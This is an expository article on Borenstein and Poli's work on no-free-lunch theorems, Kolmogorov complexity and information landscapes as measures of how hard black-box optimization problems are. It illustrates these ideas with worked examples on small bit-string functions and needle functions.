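# Borenstein and Poli on Information Landscapes, No Free Lunch and Kolmogorov Complexity

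## What do "no free lunch" and Kolmogorov complexity say about optimization?

Between 2004 and 2008 Yossi Borenstein and Riccardo Poli, computer scientists at the University of Essex, studied what makes an optimization problem hard for an algorithm that can learn about it only by trying candidate solutions. Such problems are common. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of drug design, where a chemist can test a mixture of chemicals and note how many patients recover, but has no formula to work from and pays for every test. Hill climbing, simulated annealing and genetic algorithms (which keep a population of solutions, select the better ones and vary them by mutation and recombination) all work under these conditions, and people apply them to problems that have little else in common. If one algorithm could serve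 many kinds of problem, nobody would have to tune a new one for each, but it is not obvious that one can.

The formal setting has a finite set X of candidate solutions, a finite set Y of values, and an objective function f that gives each solution a value. The aim is to find a solution with the highest value. In black-box optimization, the only way to learn about f is to evaluate it at points in X. An optimizer is a rule that uses the points and values seen so far to pick the next point to evaluate. Its optimization time on f is the number of evaluations it makes until it first finds a maximum. Computing time between evaluations doesn't count, because the evaluations usually take most of the time.

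Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, also counted only distinct evaluations when comparing algorithms, although many real algorithms revisit points. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) contains a proof that the theorems below fail for algorithms that do. But a programmer can stop an algorithm from revisiting points by adding a database of past evaluations, so the convention mostly removes an uninteresting kind of inefficiency.

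### Wolpert and Macready's theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two optimizers perform equally well on average over all functions from X to Y, when every function has equal weight. This is the first no-free-lunch (NFL) theorem for optimization. Performance can be anything computed from the sequence of values that the optimizer has seen, such as the best value after ten evaluations, or the optimization time. The theorem holds because, for any sequence of m values, the number of functions on which an optimizer produces that sequence in its first m evaluations is the same for every optimizer. Even when the goal is a maximum, hill climbing does no better than hill descending on average over all functions. An optimizer that beats random search on some functions must do worse than random search on average over the rest.

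A small example shows why. Each of three points, A, B and C, has the value 0 or 1, which gives eight possible functions. A "fixed" optimizer evaluates A, B and C in that order. An "adaptive" one starts at B, goes to A if B's value is 1 and to C if it is 0, and then evaluates the remaining point.

| Values at A, B, C | Fixed: values seen | Fixed: time | Adaptive: values seen | Adaptive: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
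| 000 | 000 | 1 | 000 | 1 |
| 001 | 001 | 3 | 010 | 2 |
| 010 | 010 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 011 | 011 | 2 | 101 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 001 | 3 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 | 011 | 2 |
| 110 | 110 | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| 111 | 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 |

On 000 every point is a maximum, so the search succeeds on the first evaluation. Each optimizer produces each of the eight possible sequences exactly once, and its times add up to 12, an average of 1.5. The adaptive optimizer saves one evaluation on each of 001, 010 and 011, but uses three more in total on 100 and 101.

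A cleverer rule would not help. Anyone who has the rule and the sequence of values can reconstruct the function. The first value belongs to B, that value determines which point came next, and so on. Two different functions therefore can't produce the same sequence, and since there are eight functions and eight sequences, each sequence occurs exactly once. English proved in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* (2000) that this one-to-one match between functions and sequences of values holds for every optimizer.

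### The exact conditions

The obvious reply is that nobody needs to optimize all functions. In 2001 Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley worked out which smaller sets the theorem still covers. They proved that all optimizers perform equally on a set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains the whole permutation closure of each of its members. The permutation closure of a function is the set of all functions obtained by reassigning its values among the points of X. The example has four closures: 000 alone, the three functions with a single 1, the three with two 1s, and 111 alone.

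If one member is removed from the set, the search orders no longer perform equally well on average. On the set {100, 010}, the order A, B, C finds the 1 after one or two evaluations, 1.5 on average. The order C, A, B takes 2.5 on average because it checks C first, and neither function has its 1 there.

Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, dropped the assumption that all functions are equally likely. Their theorem instead requires functions in the same permutation closure to have the same probability, while allowing different closures to have different probabilities. For example, no optimizer would have an advantage if 001, 010 and 100 each had a probability of 0.3 and 111 had a probability of 0.1. According to *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), several other researchers,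 including English, proved the same result independently.

For one half of the proof, all optimizers have the same average within each closure, so a weighted sum of these averages is also the same for all optimizers. For the other half, suppose that two functions f and g in the same closure have different probabilities. Let one optimizer go through X in a fixed order, and let another go through it in an order that makes g yield the same sequence of values that f yields to the first. The first optimizer gets that sequence only when f is the true function, and the second only when g is. A performance measure that awards one point for exactly that sequence, and nothing otherwise, therefore gives the two optimizers different average scores.

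That measure is contrived, and no practitioner would use it. When the condition fails, the theorem guarantees only that optimizers differ on some measure, which may not be one that anyone cares about. Igel and Toussaint call this remaining difference a "Free Appetizer". Everitt and colleagues point out that for one particular measure NFL can hold even on sets that are not closed under permutation.

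Few sets of functions meet the condition of being closed under permutation. With two possible values, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets meet it for three points, 31 of 65,535 for four points, and 511 of roughly 10^77 for eight points. Igel and Toussaint proved the general formula for these counts in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. They also recognized that the counts alone reveal little about how often the condition holds in practice, because the problems people meet are not a random draw from all sets of functions, and the closed sets might be the ones that matter.

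Their better argument uses neighborhoods. Suppose that some pairs of solutions are neighbors, such as bit strings that differ in one bit, and others are not. Suppose also that no function in a given field has its highest value next to its lowest. Reassigning a function's values can always put the highest next to the lowest, so the set of functions in that field can't be closed under permutation. A limit on the number of local minima also prevents closure if some reassignment would exceed it. Such restrictions are plausible for real problems, but they don't establish how large the resulting advantage is or which optimizer has it.

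### How long the search takes

Where NFL holds, the average optimization time depends only on the number of points and the number of maxima. If every function in the set has m maxima, Igel and Toussaint give it as

(|X| + 1) / (m + 1)

where |X| is the number of points. The formula follows from looking at the gaps. In the order of evaluation, the maxima split the other |X| − m points into m + 1 stretches, some of them perhaps empty. Over a whole permutation closure the stretches have the same average length, (|X| − m)/(m + 1). The optimizer has to get through the first stretch and then make one more evaluation, and the sum simplifies to the expression above.

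There are six ways to assign the values 0, 1 and 2 to three points, and the formula gives an average of (3 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 2 evaluations to find the value 2. With a fixed order of evaluation, the value 2 comes first in two of the six cases, second in two and third in two, so the average is 2. An optimizer that starts at A, then goes to B if it saw a 1 and to C if it saw a 0, needs 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 evaluations on the six functions, which also averages 2.

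In a set of a million points with a single maximum, every optimizer needs about half a million evaluations on average to find it.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the typical function

Kolmogorov complexity adds a way to distinguish an orderly function from a jumbled one. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, since any general-purpose language can simulate any other with a program of fixed size. Fortnow's *Kolmogorov Complexity* illustrates the idea with three 24-bit strings, all equally likely to come from flipping a fair coin. The first alternates 0 and 1. The second looks irregular, but has a 1 exactly where the position, written in binary, contains an odd number of 1s. The third has no apparent pattern, and the only way to describe it is to write it out in full.

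Listing an objective function's values in a fixed order gives a string. The function is compressible if its Kolmogorov complexity is far below the string's length.

Compressible functions are extremely rare, as a counting argument shows. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, because a program is itself a string of bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so the fraction of n-bit strings that can be shortened by more than k bits is below 2^−k. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, however long the strings are.

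English applied this to functions that take a 32-bit integer and return a 32-bit integer. The table of such a function's values has 2^32 entries of 32 bits each, or 2^37 bits (16 gigabytes). Shortening it by one part in 1,024, about 0.1 percent, saves 2^27 bits. The fraction of functions whose tables can be shortened by more than this is below 2^−134,217,728.

An optimizer can't get an orderly sequence of values from such a function either. Given the optimizer's program and the full sequence of values it obtained, one can recover the function by running the program on every possible function until the sequence matches. English concluded that the complexities of the function and the sequence differ by at most about the length of the program. A short program that runs on a random function therefore obtains a random sequence.

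English thought the randomness of most functions made optimization easy. In a random function, good values are as common as bad ones and are scattered everywhere, so blind sampling soon finds one. A million evaluations among 2^32 points have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing the best hundred-thousandth of the values. Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, offer the same randomness as one explanation for why optimization under a uniform average is hard. The two views are compatible because English considers finding a good value, while Everitt and colleagues consider finding the maximum. If a function on 2^32 points has a single maximum, finding it takes about two billion evaluations on average over the function's permutation closure. This harder task is the relevant one for Borenstein and Poli, who also measured optimization time.

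The uniform average in Wolpert and Macready's theorem is almost entirely an average over random functions, which no one could write down or would want to optimize. Real objective functions come from physical laws, engineering models or short pieces of code, and have short descriptions. So perhaps NFL applies only to random functions, and not to structured problems.

Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result...*, proved that NFL fails for a set of functions when the bound on their description length is tight enough. A permutation closure with N members must include one that takes about log2 N bits or more to describe, so a tighter bound leaves out at least one member. When NFL fails, optimizers differ on some measure, but a function with a short program may still be slow to optimize. English had already given the needle function, which is 1 at a single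 point and 0 everywhere else, as an example of a simple function that is hard to optimize. More recently, Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, study when the optima themselves tend to have low complexity.

### The order of the papers

Borenstein and Poli's titles reuse the same few phrases and are easy to mix up. The list on the *Yossi Borenstein* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography, begins with *Fitness Distributions and GA Hardness*, from the 2004 meeting of PPSN (Parallel Problem Solving from Nature). "GA" stands for genetic algorithm. Three papers followed in June 2005 at GECCO, the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference, in Washington: *Information landscapes*, *Information landscapes and problem hardness*, and *Information landscapes and the analysis of search algorithms*. An information landscape describes a problem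 by recording which solution in each pair is better, but not by how much.

Borenstein and Poli first put NFL and Kolmogorov complexity in a title in September 2005, with *No free lunch, Kolmogorov complexity and the information landscape*, at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) in Edinburgh. It is most easily confused with *Kolmogorov complexity, Optimization and Hardness*, from the next CEC, in Vancouver in July 2006. Everitt and colleagues cite the later paper.

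GECCO 2006, held in Seattle about a week before Vancouver, included a full-length paper, *Structure and metaheuristics*, and two two-page papers, *The no free lunch and realistic search algorithms* and *Classes of problems in the black box scenario*. In *Information Perspective of Optimization*, presented at PPSN 2006, Borenstein and Poli turned from the complexity of the function to the complexity of the decisions an algorithm might make during a run. Their last joint paper, on decomposing fitness functions, came out in 2007. The series ended with Borenstein's doctoral thesis at Essex, *Problem hardness for randomized search heuristics with comparison-based selection* (2008).

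## What is an information landscape, and does it predict how hard a problem is?

The usual picture of an optimization problem is a fitness landscape, an idea the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each solution is a place on a map, and its value is the height of that place. *A survey of techniques for characterising fitness landscapes* (Malan and Engelbrecht, 2013) uses Stadler's formal definition, which has three parts: the set of solutions, the objective function, and a rule for which solutions are neighbors. For bit strings, neighbors are usually strings that differ in one bit. A solution that is better than all its neighbors is a peak, and an algorithm that only moves uphill gets stuck there, even if a higher peak exists elsewhere.

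The neighborhood rule comes from the search algorithm, not the problem. A solution has different neighbors under an algorithm that flips two bits at a time than under one that flips a single bit, so the same objective function can have many fitness landscapes, with different peaks.

Researchers tried to condense a landscape into one number that would predict how hard it is for a genetic algorithm. In 1995 Jones and Forrest proposed fitness-distance correlation (FDC), the correlation between a solution's value and its distance from the nearest maximum:

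FDC = cov(value, distance) / (σ_value · σ_distance)

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. An FDC of −1 means that solutions get steadily better toward the maximum. Jones and Forrest counted a problem as easy at −0.15 or below, difficult around 0, and misleading at 0.15 or above.

Researchers kept finding counterexamples to such measures. Altenberg, Reeves and others found that FDC does not reliably predict difficulty. Counting peaks doesn't work either, because Horn and Goldberg found single-peak problems that are hard for a genetic algorithm and problems with the maximum number of peaks that are easy. According to Malan and Engelbrecht, some researchers published counterexamples to their own measures. These measures fail partly because "genetic algorithm" covers too many different algorithms, and changing the settings can make a hard problem easy.

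Borenstein and Poli first studied problem difficulty through the fitness distribution, which records how many solutions have each fitness value. But all functions in a permutation closure have the same distribution, so it can't distinguish easy functions from hard ones within a closure. In 2005 they studied comparisons between solutions instead.

### Why only the order matters

Many genetic algorithms choose parents by tournament selection, which draws two solutions at random from the population and keeps the better one. Mutation and recombination then change the parents' bits without using the objective function, so the function affects the run only by determining which of two solutions is better.

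An older method, fitness-proportional selection, gives each solution a chance of becoming the next parent in proportion to its value. If a population has four solutions with values 0, 1, 1 and 2, the best one has a 50 percent chance. If the values were 0, 10, 10 and 1,000 instead, its chance would be 98 percent. In a tournament between two random draws (which may pick the same solution twice), the best solution wins if it is drawn at least once. The chance of that is 7/16, or about 44 percent, with either set of values.

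A simple hill climber also needs only comparisons. Simulated annealing needs more, because its chance of accepting a worse solution depends on how much worse that solution is. Borenstein limited the 2008 thesis to algorithms that select by comparison.

### The matrix of comparisons

An information landscape lists the result of every possible tournament. Malan and Engelbrecht, in *Characterising the searchability of continuous optimisation problems for PSO*, restate Borenstein and Poli's definition for problems where the lowest value is best. For a maximum, the matrix M has one row and one column per solution, and its entries are

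- m_ij = 1 if f(x_i) > f(x_j)
- m_ij = 0.5 if f(x_i) = f(x_j)
- m_ij = 0 if f(x_i) < f(x_j)

Each entry is the probability that x_i beats x_j in a tournament, if a coin toss settles ties.

Much of the matrix is redundant. The entry for x_j against x_i is 1 minus the entry for x_i against x_j, and the diagonal is always 0.5. If there is a single maximum, it beats everything else, so its row and column can go too. That leaves a vector of m = (|X| − 1)(|X| − 2)/2 comparisons. The distance between two problems with their maximum at the same point is the average difference between their vectors v and w:

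D(v, w) = (1/m) Σ |v_k − w_k|

The distance is 0 if all comparisons agree and 1 if they are all reversed.

Take the four points 00, 01, 10 and 11. A function that counts ones gives them the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. A "trap" function gives them 2, 1, 1 and 3. Both have their maximum at 11, which leaves three comparisons:

| Comparison | Counting ones | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| 00 against 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 00 against 10 | 0 | 1 |
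| 01 against 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two of the three comparisons reverse, so the distance is 2/3. When fitness is the number of ones, 00 scores lower than both of its neighbors, so the search moves toward 11. In the trap, 00 scores higher than both, so these comparisons lead the search away from the maximum.

Rescaling the fitness values without changing their order leaves the information landscape's matrix unchanged. The trap's highest value could be 2.1 or 100 instead of 3, and a genetic algorithm with tournament selection would behave in exactly the same way. But FDC would change. It is −0.07 with a highest value of 2.1, −0.43 with 3, and −0.81 with 100, so the trap would go from difficult to easy by Jones and Forrest's thresholds even though the algorithm's behaviour stayed the same.

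### Predicting how well a search will do

For an optimizer that uses only comparisons, the full matrix determines how hard the problem is. Two functions with the same matrix give the optimizer the same chance of finding the maximum after any number of evaluations. Borenstein and Poli still needed a way to predict difficulty from the matrix.

Borenstein and Poli measure how hard a problem is for an algorithm by the distance D between the problem's landscape and an "optimal" one. The optimal landscape is either known to be easy for the algorithm or one on which it performs as well as it can. A small distance predicts good performance, and a large one means that many comparisons mislead the search. Borenstein and Poli reported that on a small landscape they could use the theory to predict a genetic algorithm's performance without running it.

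The matrix contains no information about which solutions are near each other, but the choice of the optimal landscape depends on that information. Counting ones is a natural reference for an algorithm that flips single bits, since each additional 1 brings it one step closer to 11. An algorithm with other moves might need a different reference.

The four points are enough to test the idea on a simple hill climber. The climber starts at a random point, tries the two neighbors in random order, moves to the first one that is better, and stops when neither is better. The table below compares five functions, with the function that counts ones as the reference.

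| Values at 00, 01, 10, 11 | Distance from counting ones | Chance of reaching 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2 (counting ones) | 0 | 100% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | 100% |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (needle) | 1/3 | 75% |
| 1, 0, 2, 3 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 2, 1, 1, 3 (trap) | 2/3 | 50% |

On the needle function, the climber fails only if it starts at 00, where both neighbors have the same value as the starting point. On the trap function, it also fails from 00, and from 01 or 10 it has an even chance of going the wrong way.

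The distance roughly predicts difficulty here, but it ranks two functions in the wrong order. The function with values 1, 0, 2 and 3 is further from the reference than the needle function is, yet the climber always solves it. One of the function's comparisons points the wrong way, from 01 to 00. But the climber does not get stuck at 00, because 10 is better still and leads to 11. The distance also counts the comparison between 01 and 10, which this climber never makes because the two strings differ in both bits.

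The weak point is the distance, which gives every comparison the same weight. But whether a misleading comparison does harm depends on how often the search makes it and what the search can do next.

The shortened vector is the same for a constant function and a needle function, because removing the row and column for 11 leaves only ties in both cases. Yet a constant function is the easiest of all, since every point is a maximum, while a needle function is among the hardest. The measure is therefore reliable only for functions with a single maximum.

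### Working backward to the algorithm

Borenstein and Poli's companion paper, *Information landscapes and the analysis of search algorithms*, uses performance to study the algorithm instead of the problem. If the landscape and the algorithm together determine performance, then an algorithm's performance on known landscapes provides information about the algorithm. Borenstein and Poli developed a model for inferring important properties of a search algorithm without knowing its specific operators, such as its form of mutation or recombination, and applied it to a simple genetic algorithm.

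The four points show how such an inference can work. Suppose someone has a hill climber but can't see its code. It always succeeds on the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. It still succeeds when they are changed to 0, 1, 2, 3 or to 0, 2, 1, 3, which alters only the comparison between 01 and 10. When the two comparisons with 00 are reversed, its success rate drops to 50 percent. The climber evidently responds to comparisons between strings that differ in one bit, and nothing suggests that it compares 01 with 10, so it probably moves by flipping single bits.

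With four points, the three solutions below the maximum can be ordered in only 13 ways (counting ties), so one could test them all. The number of orders grows too quickly to do this for any realistic problem, so a useful theory has to work with far fewer.

### Larger problems

Calculating the hardness measure requires every solution's value and the location of the maximum. For 20-bit strings, there are about a million solutions and the vector has about 550 billion entries. Evaluating every solution to fill in the vector also finds the maximum, so in its original form the measure can help explain why a problem was hard only after the problem has been solved.

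Malan and Engelbrecht cite a 2007 proof by He and colleagues that no general measure of problem difficulty can be computed in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP and BPP ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. Roughly, these mean that some problems whose solutions are quick to check can't be solved quickly, even by algorithms that make random choices.

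Logical formulas show why a connection like this is plausible. Given a formula with n true-or-false variables, we can define an objective function that is 1 for every assignment that makes the formula true and 0 for the others. If no assignment works, the function is constant and the first evaluation finds a maximum. If exactly one works, it is a needle function, and a black-box search needs about 2^(n−1) evaluations on average. A fast and always reliable measure of difficulty would distinguish these two cases, and so show whether the formula has a solution. No known algorithm can determine that quickly for all formulas.

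This still allows measures that are right only most of the time, or only for certain kinds of problem. Malan and Engelbrecht built one from the information landscape. They take a random sample of solutions and treat the best one as the optimum. Their reference function is a smooth bowl centered on that solution, so a point closer to it is always better. They then compare every pair in the sample under both functions and calculate D. D is 0 if the problem ranks the sampled points exactly as the bowl does, and about 0.5 if the two rankings are unrelated, since each comparison then has an even chance of agreeing.

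They tested the measure on particle swarm optimization (PSO), in which a group of points moves through a continuous space. Each point is drawn toward the best position it has found so far and the best that any of them has found. PSO picks these positions by comparing values, so an information landscape should suit it.

The measure behaved as expected on functions of one variable. With 500 sampled points, it was 0 for a straight line and 0.25 for the Rastrigin function, which is shaped like a bowl covered in ripples. It was 0.80 for a function whose optimum is in a hole in the middle, with the slopes around the hole leading away from it.

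Malan and Engelbrecht then tested the measure on 48 problems, made from ten standard test functions with up to 30 variables. For each problem, they sampled 5,000 points and ran PSO 30 times, with 50 particles and up to 10,000 evaluations per variable. The rank correlation between the measure and the quality of PSO's solutions was −0.56, where −1 would be a perfect prediction.

Some of the predictions were far off. The 30-variable versions of Quadric and Rana scored 0.48 and 0.50, which should make them about equally hard, but PSO solved Quadric in all 30 runs and Rana in none. The Salomon function with five variables scored only 0.16, but PSO never solved it to the required accuracy.

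Sampling causes some of the error. The reference bowl is also one of the ten test functions, so its distance should always be 0. It was 0.00 with one variable but 0.32 with 30, although PSO always solved it. With 30 variables, even the best of 5,000 random points is likely to be far from the true optimum, which puts the center of the reference bowl in the wrong place.

The comparison with FDC is also disappointing. Malan and Engelbrecht adapted FDC to samples in the same way, and its rank correlation with the information-landscape measure was −0.99 (negative because high values are good on one and bad on the other). The information landscape has the theoretical advantage of using only the order of fitness values, but the two measures ranked these problems almost identically. FDC also needs less memory, since its memory use grows in proportion to the sample size, while the information landscape's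 grows with the square of the sample size.

Malan and Engelbrecht had better results when they combined several measures. They trained a decision tree on ten, including both of these and others for ruggedness and steepness, to predict whether standard PSO would fail on a problem. The tree was right on 36 of 39 problems outside its training set, or 92 percent. But PSO failed on only six of the 39, so always predicting success would have been right 33 times. The tree correctly predicted four of the six failures and wrongly predicted failure once.

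## Does a short description make a problem easy to optimize?

Fitness-distance correlation and Borenstein and Poli's distance both compare a problem with some idea of what an easy problem looks like. Kolmogorov complexity seemed to make this comparison unnecessary. A function has a pattern that an optimizer might exploit exactly when it has a short description, so on this view the length of the shortest description measures how hard the function is.

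Guo and Hsu, in *GA-Hardness Revisited*, a two-page paper from GECCO 2003, put this idea into symbols. They measure the hardness of a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f). The optimizer's program a is also a string, so it can contain information about f, which they define as

I(a : f) = K(f) − K(f | a)

where K(f | a) is the length of the shortest program that outputs f when it gets a as an input. Guo and Hsu call I(a : f) a natural indicator of how well the optimizer performs on f. Random functions are the "hardest", because they have no structure for any algorithm to exploit. A structured function can still be hard if the algorithm looks for a different kind of structure, or if the structure leads it away from the maximum.

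The formula does not handle that last case well. Suppose a needle function on 20-bit strings has its 1 at the point s. An optimizer that evaluates s first needs one evaluation, while one that evaluates s last needs 1,048,576. Both programs encode the location of s, so I(a : f) is about 20 bits for each, although the first is the best possible optimizer for this function and the second is the worst. Guo and Hsu describe the information in a deceptive algorithm as "negative", but their formula gives it a positive value.

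Borenstein and Poli also write that nobody can design an algorithm that does better or worse than random search on a random function. But a programmer who knows where one maximum is can add its position to the program, which takes 20 bits on this set of points. K(f) is the length of the shortest description of the whole table of values, while optimizing f requires only the location of one maximum.

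Guo and Hsu did not offer K(f) as a practical test. They cite Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding any non-trivial property of a program's behavior from its text. They conclude that no general measure can predict a genetic algorithm's performance from the descriptions of the algorithm and the problem, and recommend learning a predictive model from experiments instead. But the theorem covers all programs, including ones that never stop. For a finite table of values, one could in principle calculate a genetic algorithm's expected optimization time exactly, though this would take far longer than the search. A more direct obstacle to using K(f) is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for all strings. A file compressor gives an upper limit, but the true value may be much lower.

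### Simple but hard, complex but easy

There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, and the full table of a 0/1 function on them has one bit per string. A needle function has a far shorter description, with 20 bits for the needle's position and a constant number of bits for the rule that all other values are 0. Yet by Igel and Toussaint's formula, every optimizer needs 524,288.5 evaluations on average to find the needle.

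Randomizing the search doesn't help. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives (|X| + 1)/2 as the black-box complexity of the needle functions, which is the lowest worst-case expected number of evaluations any algorithm can achieve. The proof uses Yao's minimax principle. A deterministic optimizer needs at least (|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on average over all needle positions. A randomized optimizer is a random choice among deterministic ones, so its average can't be lower, and its worst position is at least as bad as its average. Checking the points in random order achieves the bound. According to *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021), the bound implies that no hill climber, evolutionary algorithm or ant colony optimizer can solve the needle problem in subexponential expected time.

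If a coin toss decides whether each point's value is 0 or 1, the resulting function almost certainly takes about a million bits to describe. But about half the points are maxima, so the search takes about two evaluations on average, and the chance of seeing only 0s in the first 20 is less than one in a million.

The table below adds some cases in between. Each row is a permutation closure, so every optimizer has the same average over its members. The descriptions are for a typical member and omit small constants.

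| Functions on 20-bit strings | Bits to describe one | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| One 1, the rest 0 (needle) | 20 | 524,288.5 |
| Ten 1s | 178 | 95,325.2 |
| 1,000 1s | 11,470 | 1,047.5 |
| Half 1s | 1,048,566 | 2.0 |
| Every point has a different value | 19.5 million | 524,288.5 |

From the first row to the fourth, the functions become more complex and the search gets shorter. The last row has the same average search length as the first, although a typical description is nearly a million times longer. The number of maxima, not complexity, explains all of these averages.

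For long enough strings, a program that counts ones is shorter than the program for a typical needle function, because it doesn't have to store the needle's position. English therefore went too far in calling needle functions the simplest functions that are not constant. Counting ones is also very easy to optimize. On 20-bit strings, a hill climber that flips each bit once, and keeps the change if the value goes up, needs at most 21 evaluations. So a function with low complexity can be extremely easy or extremely hard to optimize.

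The needle is hard to optimize because each evaluation reveals very little information. The optimizer needs 20 bits, and the first evaluation supplies about 0.00002 bits on average, because it nearly always returns 0 and rules out only one point.

Suppose a function encrypts each 20-bit string into another 20-bit string, using a secret 128-bit key, and reads the result as a number. Like a needle function, it has a short description and a single maximum, but its values look random. Seven evaluations yield about 140 bits, which is almost always enough to identify the key. Unlimited computing power would not help with a needle function, but here an optimizer could use it to try every key, work out where the maximum is, and evaluate it on the eighth attempt. The problem is therefore easy when measured in evaluations, although no real computer could try 2^128 keys.

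### Why compressible functions don't guarantee a free lunch

In their CEC 2006 paper, Borenstein and Poli reviewed earlier research on complexity and optimization. According to Everitt and colleagues, Borenstein and Poli found that Kolmogorov complexity is not perfectly related to how searchable a function is. They also noted that needle functions have low complexity, as Schumacher, Vose and Whitley had in 2001. Simon McGregor also connected complexity with NFL in *No free lunch and algorithmic randomness* (GECCO 2006). "Algorithmic randomness" is another name for incompressibility.

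Reassigning the values of a needle function among the points only moves the needle, so the 1,048,576 needle functions on this set of points together make up one permutation closure. If they are equally likely, NFL holds for them exactly. Yet each can be described in about 20 bits plus a constant, while its full table of values takes more than a million bits.

Compressibility is a property of a single function, whereas NFL depends on which functions occur together and how probable each one is. NFL can therefore apply to real problems even if they are compressible.

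A compressible function helps to break NFL only if some rearrangement of its values is missing from the problem set or has a different probability. Suppose the set consists of all functions on a million points that can be described in at most 10,000 bits. It includes the function that is 1 on the first half of the points and 0 on the second, but excludes nearly all of that function's rearrangements, because they take about a million bits each to describe. However, it includes every rearrangement of a needle function.

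Streeter's theorem therefore applies to the set of all functions with descriptions of up to 10,000 bits, and optimizers differ on this set by at least one measure of performance. But the set includes all the needle functions, and every optimizer averages 524,288.5 evaluations on those, so any advantage must come from the other functions.

Even when NFL does not hold, finding the maximum may be no faster. Suppose that every 20-bit string's value is its number of ones, except for one hidden string with the value 21. There are 1,048,576 such functions, one for each possible hidden string, and each has a short description. NFL does not hold for this set because it is not closed under permutation: a rearrangement can give a string with three ones the value 7. An optimizer that starts with the string of 20 ones gets a good value sooner than most others. But the other strings' values do not help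 locate the hidden string, so finding it takes 524,288.5 evaluations on average for any optimizer.

Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved a result of this kind in 2006. *The program is still there* (2026) summarizes it as showing that every black-box algorithm needs as many evaluations on a trap function with a hidden optimum as on a needle function. The trap function has slopes, unlike the flat needle function, but they lead toward a local optimum.

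### What the information landscape leaves out

Kolmogorov complexity can also exaggerate how hard a function is, even one with a single maximum. Suppose a function gives each 20-bit string a 1,000-bit value, in which the first 20 bits are the string itself and the other 980 are random. Because of the random bits, the function takes roughly a billion bits to describe. But the first 20 bits determine the order of the values, so the string of 20 ones is the maximum, and changing any 0 to a 1 increases the value. The climber that flips each bit once still needs at most 21 evaluations.

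An information landscape leaves out the random digits. Its matrix of comparisons is the same as for a function that reads the string as a number, and a very short program can produce it. A function's matrix is never much more complex than the function itself, since a program for the function needs only a few more instructions to compare all the values, and it can be far simpler, as it is here. The complexity of the matrix is therefore more relevant for an optimizer that uses only comparisons.

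The needle function is still a problem, because its matrix is also easy to describe. The needle beats every other point, and all other pairs tie. But a search choosing between two tied solutions gets no guidance from the matrix.

### The complexity of decisions

In *Information Perspective of Optimization*, Borenstein and Poli begin with the set of all possible decisions an algorithm might make during a run. A function makes some of these decisions more likely than others, so they associate each function with a probability distribution over the set. They then calculate the distribution's entropy,

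H = −Σ p log2 p

where the sum is over all outcomes and p is the probability of each. The entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, and k bits when 2^k outcomes are equally likely. Borenstein and Poli conclude that the expected Kolmogorov complexity of the decisions is a better measure of difficulty than the complexity of the function, and they analyze how the entropy affects it.

Tournaments illustrate the idea. Each tournament chooses a winner between two solutions, with a coin toss for ties, and we can list the decisions for every pair. Four points with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have no ties, so only one list is possible and the entropy is 0. For the needle function 0, 0, 0, 1, three of the six pairs tie, so eight lists are equally likely and the entropy is 3 bits.

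With 2^20 points, a needle function has about 550 billion tied pairs, and all but one in 524,288 comparisons are coin tosses. The function can be described in 20 bits, but a typical list of decisions takes about 550 billion bits. By the second measure, a needle function is extremely complex, which fits its difficulty much better.

In this illustration, the expected complexity of the list is at least about H and at most about H + K(f). The upper limit holds because a program for f and a record of the coin tosses are enough to reconstruct the list. The lower limit reflects a general link between entropy and complexity. As English had noted, the expected complexity per symbol approaches the entropy for long sequences of independent random symbols.

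Rearranging a function's values does not change the number of tied pairs, so all functions in a permutation closure have the same entropy. Borenstein and Poli showed, for a restricted scenario, that each function's permutation closure corresponds to a particular entropy value, which implies bounds on an algorithm's expected performance on the functions in that closure. They chose permutation closures because these are the smallest sets on which an NFL theorem can hold.

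The tournaments suggest why entropy might limit performance. Among the needle functions, the complexity of the decisions can vary by only about 20 bits in 550 billion, so no needle function guides a search much better than another. When every point has a different value, the entropy is 0, and the complexity can range from a few bits, if the values follow the order of the strings, to about 19.5 million bits, if the order is random. An optimizer could do very well on some of these functions, even though its average performance over the closure is as bad as for the needle.

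But the entropy doesn't determine the average time. On three points, a function with one 1 and a function with two 1s each have one tied pair, but the average time is 2 evaluations for the first and 1.33 for the second.

The tournament measure also makes some easy functions look hard. Counting ones on 20-bit strings produces about 69 billion ties, so its list of decisions is far more complex than the list for a random order without ties. Most of these ties are irrelevant to a climber that flips single bits, because it never compares the strings involved. If the list includes only pairs that differ in one bit, counting ones has no ties and its entropy falls to 0. But then functions in the same closure no longer have the same entropy, because rearranging the values can put equal values on neighboring strings. Some variation is unavoidable, since a measure that is constant across a closure can't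 identify its easy members.

Random 0/1 functions remain a counterexample with either list. About half the comparisons are ties, so the decisions are very complex, but a search finds a maximum in about two evaluations. The tournament measure, like the distance between information landscapes, is unreliable for functions with many maxima.

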